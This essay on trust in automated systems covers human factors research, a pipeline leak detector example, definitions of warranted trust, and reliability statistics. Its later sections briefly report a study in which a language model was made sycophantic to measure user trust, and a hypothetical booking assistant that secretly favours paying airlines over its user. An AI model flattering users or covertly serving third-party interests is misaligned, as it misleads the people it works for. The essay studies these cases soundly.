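# Warranted and unwarranted trust in automated systems, and the attribution of agency to machines

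## Operators, automation and what trust means

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It concerns how people who supervise automated systems, such as pilots, ships' officers and control-room staff, decide when to leave a task to the machine and when to step in. Psychologists and engineers study what raises and lowers this trust and what people do as a result. Philosophers ask whether the trust is warranted, meaning that it comes from the system's real ability to do the job and would change if that ability changed. Researchers in a related area study why people so readily see goals and intentions in machines.

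### From doing a task to supervising it

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that carries out on its own a function that a person used to carry out. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a research review, defines it more broadly as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". The broader definition is useful because much automation doesn't control equipment and only determines what information a person sees.

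Automation also comes in degrees. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a ten-step scale for decisions and actions, which MITRE, a US research organisation, reprints in a paper on aviation. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At step six the person has a limited time to veto it, at step seven the computer acts and then reports, and at step ten it decides everything and ignores the person. Parasuraman and his colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and at most steps the person still has a job to do, though a different one.

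Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe the change as a move from direct control to supervisory control. A person who steers by hand acts, sees and feels the effect, and corrects. A supervisor watches a machine do this, so looking and acting are less closely linked. Much of the old feedback also disappears. When paper mills automated, operators moved from the plant floor to control rooms and lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. "I used to listen to sounds the boiler makes", one operator told the researcher Shoshana Zuboff, in an interview that Lee and See quote. He had judged the fire by its colour, and he felt uncomfortable away from it. The economic case for the change can still be strong. Lee and Seppelt note that cargo ships and tankers that once needed 30 to 40 crew can sail with 8 to 12.

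Many supervisors of this kind work in critical infrastructure, the services a country cannot go long without. The US government lists sixteen sectors, including energy, water, transport, dams, chemicals and health care. All of them use operational technology. The US standards institute NIST, in its 2023 guide to securing this technology, describes it as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. A typical unit is the control loop, in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with a target, and an actuator such as a valve or switch makes the correction. Over large distances, a central computer collects readings from remote sites and displays them to a person who can monitor or control the whole system from one room. Errors in these systems have physical consequences and can spread to other sectors. In one of NIST's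 examples, a broken radio link in a power grid leads to a blackout that stops water treatment and pipelines. NIST considers human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, but acknowledges that some processes run too fast or too precisely for people to control.

### A pipeline and its leak detector

An operator in one such room watches an oil pipeline on screens that show pressures and flows along the line. A program analyses the same figures for signs of a leak and either sounds an alarm or stays silent. This is an ordinary arrangement. The US rule, which FindLaw publishes as *§ 49.195.444 Leak detection*, requires companies that use such software on hazardous liquid pipelines to follow the industry's standard for it, including for dispatcher training. The industry calls the person at the desk a controller, whom the Railroad Commission of Texas, a state pipeline regulator,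 describes as a qualified individual who monitors and controls the line remotely and has the authority to act. In the industry, "operator" often means the company. Here, as in research on automation, it means the person who supervises the system and can step in.

The American Petroleum Institute's *Computational Pipeline Monitoring for Liquid Pipelines* (2002), an earlier edition of that standard, describes software that infers the state of a pipeline from measurements taken inside it, such as flow, pressure, temperature and density. The software does not detect escaped oil directly, but raises an alarm when some quantity passes a set limit. One of the simpler methods compares the volume entering the line with the volume leaving it. A shortfall may mean a leak, but it may also mean that somebody has just started a pump or switched a valve, or that a meter has drifted out of calibration.

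The standard therefore sorts alarms into three classes: faulty or missing data, unusual operating conditions, and a possible leak. Many programs provide just one type of alarm, so a person has to work out the cause. In most cases the operator also makes the final decision about whether there is a leak. Some lines can shut down without human approval, which puts them several steps higher on the ten-step scale.

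Silence is harder to interpret than an alarm. Every detector has a size threshold below which it cannot be expected to find a leak, so silence may mean that the pipe is sound, that the leak is small, or that the detector has stopped working. According to the standard, some alarms without a leak may improve the program's credibility because they show operators that it is running. Too many will damage its credibility and "may create complacency", the habit of checking less than the risks call for.

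### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what is wrong with this kind of job, before most control rooms had their present form. Designers may think of operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate whatever they can. Operators are left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" to which perhaps nobody has given much thought. They have to watch that the automation is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone who can.

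Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and that skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they often use. Operators also need a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. She observes that people who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Being out of practice matters most at takeover, because something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

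Operators also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cites laboratory work on vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but she asks who will notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A more basic problem is that a company installs a computer because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can, and then asks a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge writes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", since the operator cannot follow the calculation as it runs and can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable.

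She recommends that operators practice at the controls during every shift or, if that isn't possible, on a simulator. But no one can program a simulator with faults that no one has foreseen. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge reports no experiment of her own, and parts of her argument are inferences from a few studies and her knowledge of industrial plants. Later observations fit it fairly well. Lee and Seppelt report that some pilots switch off the autopilot to maintain their flying skills. They also report that a flight management computer reduces work during the quiet stretches of a flight but adds programming work in the busy minutes before landing. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her point beyond automation, arguing that the field tends to treat variation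 in how people perform as a liability, even though few of its standard solutions would work without that variation.

The pipeline operator is a milder case than the one Bainbridge considered, because pipeline operators still start pumps and switch valves and so keep some feel for the line. Bainbridge grants that people notice odd behaviour in the quantities they handle in their own work, and that frequent alarms give operators practice in thinking about the process. With a leak detector, though, much of that practice may come from false alarms, which make operators trust the detector less.

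### Trust as an attitude

An operator who cannot watch everything or redo the program's calculations has to decide how far to rely on it. Lee and See argue that trust guides much of this decision when a system is too complex to understand fully. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. They use "agent" for a person or a piece of automation that acts on someone's behalf, and the word does not imply that the machine wants anything.

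Other researchers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See call it an attitude, following a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Suppose an operator knows that the leak detector caught a test leak last spring. She feels she can count on it, so she intends to shut the line down at its next alarm, and when the alarm comes she does. Her trust is the feeling that she can count on the detector. Her knowledge of the test helped produce that feeling, and the shutdown depends on other things besides trust.

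The remaining parts of the definition limit where the word applies. The operator must have a goal, here to keep oil in the pipe without stopping the flow unnecessarily, and must depend on the detector to achieve it. She must also face uncertainty, because if she could see the whole pipe at a glance, the question of trusting the program would hardly come up. Finally, she must be vulnerable. A missed leak can poison a river, and a needless shutdown costs money and may damage her standing with her employer.

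Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what a system indicates or leaving a task to it. An operator relies on the detector when she shuts the line down because of an alarm, and also when she doesn't look for a problem because there is no alarm. Lee and Seppelt call the first case compliance and keep "reliance" for leaving a function to the machine, but both count as reliance in the wider sense. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but not always. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so isn't worth the effort. Conversely, an operator with five other problems on her screens may accept the detector's result despite real doubts because she has no time to check it. Reliance also depends on people's confidence in themselves. In a study of a route-planning aid that Lee and Seppelt cite, the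 gap between people's trust in the aid and their confidence in their own ability strongly predicted whether they relied on it. In another study, which Lee and See cite, people were more likely to reject an automated aid than a human one even though they said they preferred the automated one. A researcher who measures only what people say, or only what they do, can therefore misjudge how much they trust a system.

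Trust and reliance describe the operator, while reliability and trustworthiness describe the machine. Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. (Pipeline engineers can use the word more narrowly. In a list of performance measures from the Railroad Commission of Texas, "reliability" is the frequency of false alarms, and the smallest detectable leak comes under "sensitivity".) Trustworthiness is the system's ability to do what someone trusts it to do, so it depends on what that person needs from it. A detector that catches every leak above its threshold and never raises a false alarm is perfectly reliable for those leaks, but it is not trustworthy for an operator who counts on it to find a seep too slow for it to detect.

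### Performance, process and purpose

Following earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray, Lee and See describe three kinds of information that trust can draw on. *Performance* is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability, predictability and competence at the operator's task. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended.

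An operator who has seen the leak detector respond correctly to test withdrawals of oil can judge it by its performance. If she knows that it balances volumes, and that starting a pump temporarily upsets the balance, she understands its process and has some reason to discount an alarm at that moment. If she knows only that the company bought it to catch large ruptures, she knows its purpose, which is enough reason not to expect it to find a seep.

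The three bases of trust support inferences about each other. A good record suggests a sound method, and someone who knows the method can guess how the system will perform in untried conditions. Lee and See suggest that trust with several bases is steadier than trust with one. Part of their support comes from research on personal relationships, including romantic ones, and it is uncertain how much of that applies to a leak detector. For instance, trust in machines seems to develop in a different order. Trust between people often begins with predictability and ends in faith, but in an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith.

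Purpose is also where the comparison with people is weakest. Loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people, but automation, Lee and See write, "lacks intentionality" and has only the intent its designers built into it. They add that people may still attribute motives to a machine, especially as it becomes more sophisticated or begins to speak. Sometimes trust rests on none of the three bases. Lee and Seppelt cite studies in which it depended on the interface's colours and layout, which seemed unrelated to the system's capabilities.

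### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance on automation misuse and under-reliance disuse. Misuse can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. The term does not imply bad intent. Lee and See describe people who inadvertently violate the assumptions on which the automation depends. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed an electronic chart for more than 24 hours after the ship had lost its satellite position signal, and the ship ran aground. Disuse involves neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

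Trust partly explains both the misuse and the disuse of automation. Lee and See expect misuse when trust exceeds what a system can do, and disuse when trust falls short of it. They call the match between trust and capability "calibration", and use "resolution" to mean how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability.

Parasuraman and Riley write that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm limit without considering how rare the event is. Because leaks are rare, even a detector that seldom errs can produce more false alarms than true ones, and tightening the limit to catch smaller leaks will usually produce more false alarms. An operator who has stopped believing the alarms may be responding sensibly to what she has seen, but she will still miss the real leak.

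Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's role is then made up of whatever tasks the machine leaves over, a problem Bainbridge also described. They argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which means that some operator errors originate in decisions made by designers and managers.

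## What makes trust warranted

An operator's trust can match what a system can do by accident. Suppose two operators each trust their leak detector to catch most leaks, and both detectors do. One operator has watched hers respond to monthly test withdrawals of oil, while the other is reassured by the sharp graphics on new screens. For now, they rely on their detectors in the same way and get the same results. If both detectors start to fail, the operator who watches the tests will probably notice first.

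In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2021) based a definition on this difference. They take AI to be automation to which the user attributes intent, but their idea of warrant does not depend on that attribution and applies equally to a leak detector.

### Trust in a contract

Jacovi and colleagues start their definition from the specific thing a person trusts a system to do, which they call a contract. They take the idea from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant, who analysed trust between people as a belief that someone will keep a commitment. A contract can be implicit, but Jacovi and colleagues want anyone who discusses trust in an AI system to spell it out, including the conditions under which it holds. They quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents and is equally confident that it will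 crash on long ones. Describing his attitude requires two contracts rather than a single level of trust.

A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can fulfill that contract. The pipeline operator may count on her detector to catch a rupture within minutes, and not to raise an alarm when somebody starts a pump. A detector that catches every rupture but raises an alarm at every pump start is trustworthy about ruptures but not about pump starts. Contracts can also concern things other than accuracy. Each of the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, which include privacy and fairness, can be the basis of a contract.

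Jacovi and colleagues illustrate why overall accuracy is a poor guide by imagining a program that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. But its errors follow a pattern, and an explanation reveals that it is usually right about one kind of case, so a user who knows this can trust it for that kind. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, reply that the explanation does not make the program more accurate and at best improves the accuracy of a person's use of it. They argue that this makes it unclear whether the user trusts the program or others trust the program and user together.

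In a control room, a detector that raises an alarm at every pump start may be nearly useless to a novice but serviceable to someone who knows that it does this. A contract should therefore state whether the software can meet its terms alone or only with a trained operator at the desk.

### Trust that trustworthiness causes

On this account, a person trusts a system when she perceives it as trustworthy to a contract and accepts vulnerability to what it does. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise, even if the system is trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues use "cause" in the interventionist sense, in which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. So for her trust to be warranted, it must be possible, at least in theory, to change it by changing the system's ability to keep the contract.

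Jacovi and colleagues use a polished interface as an example. A large budget often gives a project both a good model and a good-looking interface, so the two tend to occur together even though neither causes the other. A user who trusts the model because of its interface would keep trusting it if someone secretly made its predictions worse. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and others in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing the doctors' accuracy.

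The definition suggests a test with three steps:

1. Measure how far people trust the system.
2. Change how well it really performs, by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

The amount that trust changes when a system's reliability changes indicates how much of that trust is warranted. An engineer could measure this for a leak detector on a simulator. She would ask operators how much they rely on the detector, make it miss more leaks without telling them, and ask again after they had worked with it for some weeks. Operators whose trust has not changed must be trusting the detector for some reason other than its reliability.

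Jacovi and colleagues did not run such an experiment, and they call methods for judging warrant underdeveloped. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports one that comes close. The experimenters gave one group of participants a language model made sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and gave a control group a model without this change. Trust, measured by questionnaire, fell significantly over the task in the first group (p = 0.0016) and did not change significantly in the control group (p = 0.26). The control group also used its model more often and followed its answers more often. This is roughly what one would expect if trust follows trustworthiness. But sycophancy changes a model's manner as well as the quality of its answers, and some participants may have disliked the flattery. A clean test would change the model's performance and nothing else that users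 notice.

Participants must also face real uncertainty and have something to lose, or there is no trust to measure. Jacovi and colleagues judged that only two or three of seven datasets that researchers commonly use to study explanations of language models involved enough effort and risk for questions about trust to make sense.

### Following the reasoning and watching the results

Trustworthiness can cause trust in two ways, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic and extrinsic. These correspond roughly to what Lee and See call process and performance.

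A person has intrinsic trust in a system when she understands how it really reaches its results and this fits her own view of how someone should reach them. An operator has this kind of trust if she knows that the detector balances volumes and sees that an alarm followed a lasting shortfall with no change at the pumps, because she would have reasoned the same way. Simplicity alone does not produce intrinsic trust. Anyone can read a small decision tree, but a layperson with no idea how a diagnosis should proceed cannot tell whether the tree is a good one. A clear explanation that misdescribes the system doesn't produce it either, because the operator would be relying on a false account of how the detector works.

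Extrinsic trust comes from observed results. Jacovi and colleagues compare it to trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. They describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation. It requires both a trustworthy system and a trustworthy evaluation, which only a system capable of keeping the contract could pass. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, results from actual use, or tests on cases with known answers. Results from use are realistic, but nobody controls which cases arise. A test can focus on one contract, but its cases may not resemble those that arise in later use.

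Suppose the pipeline company withdraws test oil only on quiet afternoons, when the line is running steadily. The detector passes every time, and the operator comes to trust it during pump starts as well. The tests could not have exposed a weakness there, so they do not warrant her trust about pump starts, however many the detector has passed. (How much a run of successes proves even under the right conditions is a separate, statistical question.)

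Distrust can be warranted too. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish it from a lack of trust, because a person who distrusts a system believes that it may fail her and therefore avoids depending on it. Her distrust is warranted if the system's inability to keep the contract causes it. An operator who knows that her detector cannot find a slow seep, and sends someone to walk the line, has warranted distrust about seeps and may still trust the detector fully about ruptures. Designers should want users to have warranted distrust, since few systems keep every contract, and a user who knows which ones a system breaks can still use it well. Starke and Ienca (2022) give a medical example in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*. A patient from an ethnic minority has good reason to distrust a diagnostic system if its developers trained it only on data from other populations. Another patient might distrust the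 same system because of a conspiracy theory about the company's chief executive. His distrust would be unwarranted even though the system is bad, because he would avoid a good one just as readily.

### Warrant and match

Whether trust depends on the system's abilities is a separate question from whether the level of trust fits those abilities. The table shows the possible combinations for an operator who expects her detector to catch some share of leaks above its size threshold.

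| | Her trust fits the detector's ability | Her trust is too high or too low |
|---|---|---|
| Her trust depends on the detector's ability (warranted) | She follows the test results and expects it to catch nine leaks in ten. It does. | She follows the test results but overreacts. After one missed test she expects it to catch two in ten. It still catches nine. |
| Her trust does not depend on the detector's ability (unwarranted) | She likes the new screens and expects nine in ten. It catches nine, so she is right by luck. | She likes the new screens and expects nine in ten. It catches five. |

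If a meter drifts and the detector starts to miss leaks, the operator in the top left cell will see worse test results and lower her expectations. The operator who overreacted is making a serious mistake, because she will ignore good alarms. But she is looking at the right evidence, so a few months of passed tests should restore her trust.

The lucky operator is the hardest to identify because she acts sensibly, and a survey comparing her trust with the detector's performance would show no problem. When the meter drifts, her screens look as good as before, so her trust stays the same and she moves into the bottom right cell.

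Writers on trust often merge the question of whether trust matches a system's trustworthiness with the question of whether that trustworthiness caused it. Jacovi and colleagues do so when they remark that people sometimes describe warranted trust as trust "calibrated with trustworthiness". *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) uses this as its definition. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 papers and found one that defined warranted trust as a match between actual and perceived capabilities, alongside the causal definition. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, which reports the views of an international expert panel, uses "warranted" for trust that is justified, plausible and well grounded. These are reasonable goals, but a survey that finds a good match does not show that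 the trust is warranted in the causal sense. Ferrario and Loi note that calibrated trust need not be warranted, and Mehrotra and colleagues agree that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

The lucky operator's trust is a concern even though she gets the same results. Starke and Ienca consider a patient who trusts a good medical system merely because it is convenient to use. He gets the right drug and comes to no harm. They object to the habit, because someone who trusts a system without checking whether it is trustworthy will probably trust bad systems too. In a control room, the operator also has to stay lucky for longer, since she may use the same detector for years while meters age and the company changes the line.

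Jacovi and colleagues go further, concluding that trust is ethically desirable only if warranted. Ferrario and Loi find this too extreme, because unwarranted trust can sometimes benefit everybody it affects. They seem right about single occasions. If the lucky operator shuts down the line at a true alarm, the river stays clean even if she trusted the system because of its graphics. Warrant mainly protects against change, and it matters more the longer someone will depend on a system and the less anyone else checks it.

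### A small drop, a certificate and a friendly voice

Suppose a fault cuts a detector's reliability from 99% to 60%. An operator who used to expect it to be right 99 times in 100 notices some errors and now expects 95. Her trust changed because the detector changed, so it literally meets the definition of warranted trust, but she still trusts the detector far too much. Ferrario and Loi note more generally that, since trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, a causal link between them "does not justify a specific level of trust".

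Jacovi and colleagues partly answer the objection, because they measure warrant by how much trust changes. The operator's expectation fell by 4 points while reliability fell by 39, so her trust changed only about a tenth as much as it should have. But the amount of change is a poor measure by itself. If reliability falls from 99% to 95% and another operator's expectation falls from 99% to 10%, her trust has changed far more than the first operator's, but she is no better a judge of the detector. The objection therefore succeeds against the yes-or-no definition, and it also shows that the test should score how closely the change in trust matches the change in performance.

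The words "theoretically possible" cause a related problem, because almost any trust would be lost if performance changed enough. Even the admirer of the new screens would stop trusting a detector that missed a rupture outside her window. If that were enough to make her trust warranted, the interface example would no longer show unwarranted trust. The definition needs to specify a range of changes, large enough to matter for the contract but well short of a disaster nobody could overlook.

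Whether trust based on a certificate passes the causal test can depend on when the system changes. Starke and Ienca accept that patients who cannot assess a medical system themselves may rely on a regulator's approval, provided it is based on suitable trials, and Jacovi and colleagues count an expert's judgement as a source of extrinsic trust. An operator might likewise trust her detector because an independent laboratory certified it. If someone had made the detector worse before the laboratory examined it, the laboratory would have refused the certificate and she would not have trusted the detector. If someone makes it worse a year later, she still has the certificate and goes on trusting the detector. Her trust passes the causal test in the first case and fails it in the second, and the definition does not specify which case counts.

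The certificate is best understood as warranting trust in what the detector could do on the day it was examined. It warrants trust today only if someone would have withdrawn it had the detector got worse. Monthly tests have a milder version of this weakness, because an operator may go on trusting a detector for another month if it fails the day after a test. The definition therefore needs a time limit, but the case doesn't show that certificates are a bad basis for trust.

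Trust in a certificate also depends on the people who issue it. Jacovi and colleagues treat an expert's trustworthiness as a matter of trust between people, to which their notion of warrant does not apply. That would leave the certifiers unexamined. But one need not decide whether the laboratory's staff have goodwill before asking whether the laboratory would have refused to certify a poor detector.

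The friendly voice is the most awkward case for the definition. Suppose a manufacturer gives its detectors a warm, calm voice only if they pass a demanding test. An operator who doesn't know about this policy trusts her detector because she likes the voice. In the interface example, budget produced both the good model and the good looks, but here the detector's quality is the reason it has the voice. If the detector had been worse, it would have had no voice, and she would have trusted it less. By the definition her trust is warranted, although she would feel the same about a rival's detector that had a friendly voice but had passed no test.

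One response is to accept the result and treat the voice as evidence of the detector's quality, even though she doesn't know she is using it that way. Schlicker and Langer's model, described in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), supports something like this. It holds that people cannot observe trustworthiness directly and have to infer it from cues, and that the accuracy of the inference depends partly on how well the cues track real quality in the setting where people encounter them. Where only good detectors have the voice, it is an excellent cue. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) likewise allows cues from outside the AI model as long as they provide evidence about its ability, its developers' intentions or its process.

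Ferrario and Loi hold that trust should be both warranted and justified, meaning that the person has good reason to believe the system is trustworthy. The operator charmed by the voice has no such reason. In their example of warranted but unjustified trust, a physician stops checking a medical system's results because a new function displays summary statistics about its training data. They compare justified but unwarranted trust to a Gettier case, the philosopher's term for a belief that is well supported but true only by accident. For example, an operator might rely on a careful test report about another detector that a clerk has filed under hers, when hers happens to be just as good. Ferrario and Loi think such cases have little practical interest, but they may be less unusual in a control room, since a sound report that predates a change to the pipeline can put an operator in much the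 same position.

The voice case succeeds as an objection if warranted trust is supposed to be everything one could want from trust, but it is a weaker one if "warranted" means only that the trust depends on the system's abilities. The operator's trust does depend on them, but only as long as the manufacturer keeps its policy and she meets no other talking machines.

Trust in a system to keep a contract could then be defined as warranted to the extent that it would follow changes in the system's ability to keep that contract, roughly in proportion, across the changes that might plausibly occur, and soon enough to affect what the person does. This definition makes warrant a matter of degree and handles the cases of the small drop and the certificate. An operator who always expects five points too much but adjusts correctly to every change would still meet it, so both columns of the table are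 still necessary. Having good reasons for the trust is best treated as a separate requirement, which matters most when the person moves to a new system and needs to know which of her old grounds for trust still apply.

### Competence and alignment

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) consider assistants that plan and act for a user across many tasks, such as organising a party and paying for the venue. They argue that users place trust in both the assistant and its developer, and that in each case this trust concerns competence (the ability to do what the user expects) and alignment (fit with the user's values and interests). Trust is justified if the assistant is competent and aligned, and if its developer has the skill and motives to make it so.

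Their best example is an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a trusted friend who knows her preferences, but by design it tends to choose airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access to her. A test of whether it can find and book flights would reveal nothing wrong, because the assistant is entirely competent.

A contract could cover an assistant that favours flights that pay commission. Jacovi and colleagues say that an automated system has no intent of its own, and that the developer's intent shows up in which contracts the system can keep. The user could trust the assistant to "choose the flight that suits me best, whoever pays commission", and the assistant would plainly break that contract. Much of alignment therefore fits their account once somebody has written the contract down. But users may not think of the contracts they need, and a developer can change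 the system after they have come to trust it. Manzini and colleagues tell users to look at the developer's incentives, where such problems are likely to start. Jacovi and colleagues leave trust in the developer for future work because it is trust between people, and they call the question of whether it is warranted ill-defined.

The difference matters even for a leak detector. A supplier tired of complaints about false alarms might raise the alarm threshold in a software update. The software would work as the supplier intended, but operators unaware of the new threshold would still trust it to catch leaks it now misses. The causal account explains what is wrong with their trust after the update, but an account that includes the supplier's motives gives them a reason to ask about the update beforehand.

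Manzini and colleagues deal less well with trust that is right only by luck. They distinguish two senses of "justified". In the first, trust is justified when its target is in fact trustworthy, which would include the operator who likes her screens and happens to have a good detector. In the second, which they use when discussing what users should do, trust is justified when the available evidence gives the person good reason for it. The second sense is better, but it doesn't require the evidence to cause the trust, so it would still include a person who has good evidence but trusts the system because of its voice.

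They want evidence from the design of the assistant, from the developer's organisation (internal review and published risk frameworks, for instance) and from outside bodies such as regulators and auditors. The outside evidence is needed because a developer has commercial reasons to present itself well. They leave open how much evidence is enough and whose values an assistant should follow when a user's wishes are harmful. In 2024 they described their account as speculative because the kind of assistant they had in mind was not yet in use.

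People seem to judge AI systems on both performance and morality. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology, separates performance trust from moral trust, which concerns whether a system seems ethical and sincere. It notes that a system can be highly capable but deceptive. The causal test can accommodate moral trust if the experimenter varies the system's conduct and not its skill. For the holiday assistant, she would keep its skill at booking the same, change whether it favours the companies that pay, and see whether the user's trust falls.

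## What a record of reliable performance can justify

An operator who trusts her leak detector because it keeps passing tests has what Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust. How much trust the tests justify depends on how many there have been. Suppose her company withdraws oil once a month to test the detector, and it catches all twelve withdrawals in a year. A detector that misses one leak in ten would still pass twelve tests in a row 28% of the time, so this record doesn't show that hers catches every leak.

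### The rule of three

After n trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 failures per 1,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

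The rule follows from the chance of n successes in a row, which is (1 − p)^n if each trial fails with probability p. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were above this bound, n successes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate lies below the bound, because calculating that probability also requires specifying how likely the different rates seemed before the trials began.

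If a company's leak detector passes twelve tests without a miss, the exact 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 22%. To support the claim that the detector misses fewer than 1% of leaks, the company would need about 300 tests without a miss, which would take 25 years at one test a month.

Even these figures assume that every trial has the same chance of failure, that one result does not affect or predict another, that the trials resemble later use, and that somebody noticed any failure that occurred. Twelve withdrawals of the same size from the same valve are closer to one test repeated twelve times than to twelve independent tests. A leak detector may never have missed a leak only because the pipe has never leaked. A thousand days on a sound pipe give the detector a thousand chances to raise a false alarm, but they do not test whether it can find a leak.

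Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that the rule of three ignores what people already know. In their example, the standard contrast agent for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk. An analyst who expects at the start that the two are about equally risky, and is 95% sure that the new one is less than five times as risky, gets a bound of 0.11%. The shorter the record, the more the starting assumption matters. With 10 clean trials, the bound can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on which of several supposedly neutral assumptions the analyst picks.

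Their objection is a good one for leak detectors. An operator who understands how the software balances volumes and knows that it has worked on forty similar lines can reasonably trust it more than twelve tests alone would support. The additional trust depends on how similar those lines really are.

### Very low failure rates

A leak detector that misses one leak in a hundred may be good enough, but some other systems have to be far more reliable. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this isn't absurdly strict, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

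It is difficult to find out whether a system meets a very strict reliability requirement. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. One failure is also too few for a good estimate. If the testers hoped to see no failures and apply the rule of three, they would need three times as long.

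Engineers have tried to shorten the wait by extrapolating from debugging. They record how the failure rate falls as they remove each bug, fit a curve, and use it to predict when the program will be reliable enough. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers found six bugs. On the fitted curve, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

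Littlewood and Strigini also consider someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing. Given how they represent that ignorance, the chance that it runs for a further s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so it has an even chance of lasting another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, she can be 95% sure of only about 53 more. Someone who starts with more confidence can end with more, but most of that confidence was there before the test. An operator who supervised one system for a 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year, and never saw it fail, could bound its failure rate at about one in 27,000 hours, which is a good record but still tens of thousands of times higher than one in a billion hours.

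Such systems may still fail rarely. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches, which contained complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. They claim that tests alone cannot show beforehand that a system is this reliable, and other evidence helps less than one might hope. If a company's method has produced n successful systems out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next system fails is still one in twelve. Mathematical proofs can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may misdescribe the world.

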